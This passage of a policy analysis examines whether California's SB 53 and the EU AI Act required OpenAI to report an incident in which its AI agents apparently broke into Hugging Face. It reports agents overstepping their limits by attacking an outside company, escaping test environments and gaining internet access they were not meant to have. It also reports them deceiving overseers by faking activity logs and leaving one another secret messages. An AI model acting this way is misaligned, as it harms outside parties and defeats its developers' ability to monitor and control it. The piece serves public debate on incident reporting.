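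Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

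SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the New York and Illinois laws define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from LawAI, went through them soon after the disclosure:

| Reportable incident | What the law also requires | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
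| A catastrophic risk causes harm | A disaster on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to produce it, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

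Only the fourth category was a serious possibility. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet each of its conditions individually but doubted that it met all of them.

They were unsure about deception because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. In late August, a report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This evidence makes the deception condition much easier to satisfy.

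KQED reads the next condition as a full exemption for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better because the exemption covers tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, so an attack on an outside company was not part of the plan.

The last condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena argue that the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a disaster with 50 victims. They add that greater hacking skill alone can't be enough, because most improvements in AI models raise the possible consequences of what the models do. A respectable counterargument is that the models falsified their logs and attacked a company on their own initiative, which is close to what legislators presumably had in mind when they wrote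 the clause. No court has chosen between these readings.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. SB 1047's list of incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. Wiener has a stronger case about the rest of SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

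### What a report would have added

Even if the law had clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, the report would have given the state very little information. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. OpenAI voluntarily told the public more than that. Officials would still have lacked the facts needed to judge how worrying the incident was, such as how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the models had and how long OpenAI took to notice.

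An earlier report might have been more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If SB 53 had covered that activity, and OpenAI had recognised it as an incident at the time, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, by mid-June at the latest, a month before Hugging Face's announcement. The state might have done nothing with the report, but it could have asked what the company was doing to prevent something worse.

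Arnold and Llerena also object that the fourth category is circular. A developer has to report an incident only once it knows that the incident involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe, which is what the report is supposed to help people find out. They would base reporting on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field, or revealed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in meets all three tests.

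Agents surprise their developers every day, mostly in trivial ways, and a law that required a report each time would make the few serious events hard to find. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting burden to the category of event. A light duty can cover a wide range of events, a periodic report can collect those that aren't urgent, and an agency can narrow the list by regulation as it learns which ones matter. This seems workable if the agency has enough technical staff to read the reports.

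### The same incident in Europe

OpenAI also disclosed the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made the incident reportable, although future incidents may not be.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced by DLA Piper (2025), includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, and "serious harm to property or the environment", with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

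DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague. Vagueness is a bigger problem in a ban than in a reporting duty, because a cautious company can meet a reporting duty by sending a short report. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by publishing a template and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The EU's reporting duty may still miss some incidents inside laboratories. The Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, so it less clearly covers a break-in by a model that its developer never releases than one by a commercial product.

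The incident did little to test enforcement, because the Commission's power to fine developers began only after the break-in, and OpenAI had already told the public what happened. Enforcement would be harder if a developer denied that an incident was serious or refused to hand over its logs.

### Incidents that companies chose to disclose

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the weeks after OpenAI did. Reuters then linked OpenAI to a May attack that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website. SB 53 covered none of these incidents, according to Mission Local. KQED's July report notes that developers that had announced no incidents may still have had them.

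Comparing companies by the number of incidents they announce would therefore be a mistake, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, but the true number could be much higher, and it depends on how minor an escape can be and still count.

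Reports under SB 53 won't fill the gap quickly. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill exempts critical incident reports from public-records requests, along with developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. If those totals are close to zero, readers won't know whether incidents are rare or the law's four incident categories are too narrow.

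Outside investigators also had limited access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research only 18 days of activity to examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Their findings about the agents' behaviour are valuable, but Calvin notes that they don't establish what OpenAI knew and when. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened his own investigation, which may do so.

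It is also unclear from these cases whether the state laws made developers more careful. The leading companies all operate under SB 53, so there is no similar group outside it for comparison. OpenAI might have published its account even without a law, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

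OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to prove deception or count injuries. Because it includes the word "could", a developer would also not have to wait until an outsider lost data. But the definition is narrow. The day before it took responsibility for the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If that model did not get past anyone else's security, the definition would not cover it, even though OpenAI had lost control in much the same way. The definition would also not cover a model that interfered only with its own developer's monitoring.

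OpenAI's request concerns what a developer must do more than what triggers the law. SB 53 already covers a developer once it starts training a frontier model, but its main reports on individual models are due at release. OpenAI's change would add a duty in the months before release, when a laboratory may be running its most capable model with the fewest safeguards.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument about compliance costs to Newsom a year earlier: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

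Legislators could address most of this concern by limiting the monitoring duty to SB 53's upper tier. But a small company with a model as capable as OpenAI's could cause the same kind of incident. A reasonable compromise would be a cheaper duty for companies in the lower tier, such as reporting any break-in they discover.

### Astra, the pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's own framework also had a gap in July. It required cyber safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI didn't announce that Astra might have reached that level until three weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The framework therefore required little for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

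The trigger failed here because OpenAI had set the level for safeguards during development above the capability its models needed to break into a real company. A lower level, such as High, would have done better. The monitoring rule that OpenAI adopted in August, which starts at Sol's level of capability, would have applied to both models OpenAI named.

Once the Critical level applied, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, The Next Web reports. Research and customer products continued.

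It is hard to know how much the framework contributed to the pauses. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and might have paused even if the framework had defined no capability levels. A better test would be a model that reached Critical when there had been no recent security failure and a competitor was about to release its own model. Still, the pauses harmed OpenAI, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity.

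The 11-day pause in September had a different cause. A research model had gained internet access that OpenAI meant to deny it, so the pause depended on the model's access rather than its capability level.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

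A rule based on hacking scores would not have caught this problem, because GPT-6.1 Astra could have scored the same as the version already on sale and still been less trustworthy. Tests for deception are too unsettled to be a law's only trigger. But OpenAI evidently found its results clear enough to give up a release, so a regulator could at least require developers to run such tests and report the results.

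### California's review of its own law

On 18 September, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). A working group had two months to recommend changes.

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 October, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report dangerous models to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause one that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Like a listing, such an order would name a single model, but only after a judge had seen evidence. OpenAI's letter five days later supported shutdown controls and auditors inside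 companies but did not back court orders of this kind.

California published its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, a California review, apparently this one, found that SB 53 failed to cover the summer's incidents because of its 10^26 FLOP threshold. That explanation differs from LawAI's and from the one Snow gave the legislature. The Governor of California's summary of the recommendations supports parts of both the threshold explanation and theirs. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, which addresses the narrow list of incidents, and set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute threshold matter less.

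For the Hugging Face case, the two explanations can be separated by changing one part of the law at a time:

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have owed a report? |
|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and keep the four categories | Probably not, because the disputed conditions would still apply |
| Keep 10^26 FLOP and make any break-in at another company reportable | Yes, if at least one of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP |
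| Make both changes | Almost certainly |

The list of incidents was the main defect, because lowering the compute threshold alone would probably have achieved nothing. The threshold may have been a second defect. All four categories of incident require a frontier model to be involved, directly or through the harm it causes, and outsiders don't know whether the two models used enough computation to meet the threshold. Comparison with the EU can't settle whether the threshold mattered, because the EU has both a broader definition of an incident and a lower compute threshold.

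At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Officials could resolve much of this uncertainty by requiring each large developer to tell the state, confidentially, which of its models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom announced on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for new AI laws before they pass. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the review. A special session could put them into effect immediately, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one. He has promised "full incident reporting" and "real shutdown authority". If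 legislators widen the list of reportable incidents but leave the compute threshold unchanged, Anthropic might still not have to report a break-in to another company's systems by a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.
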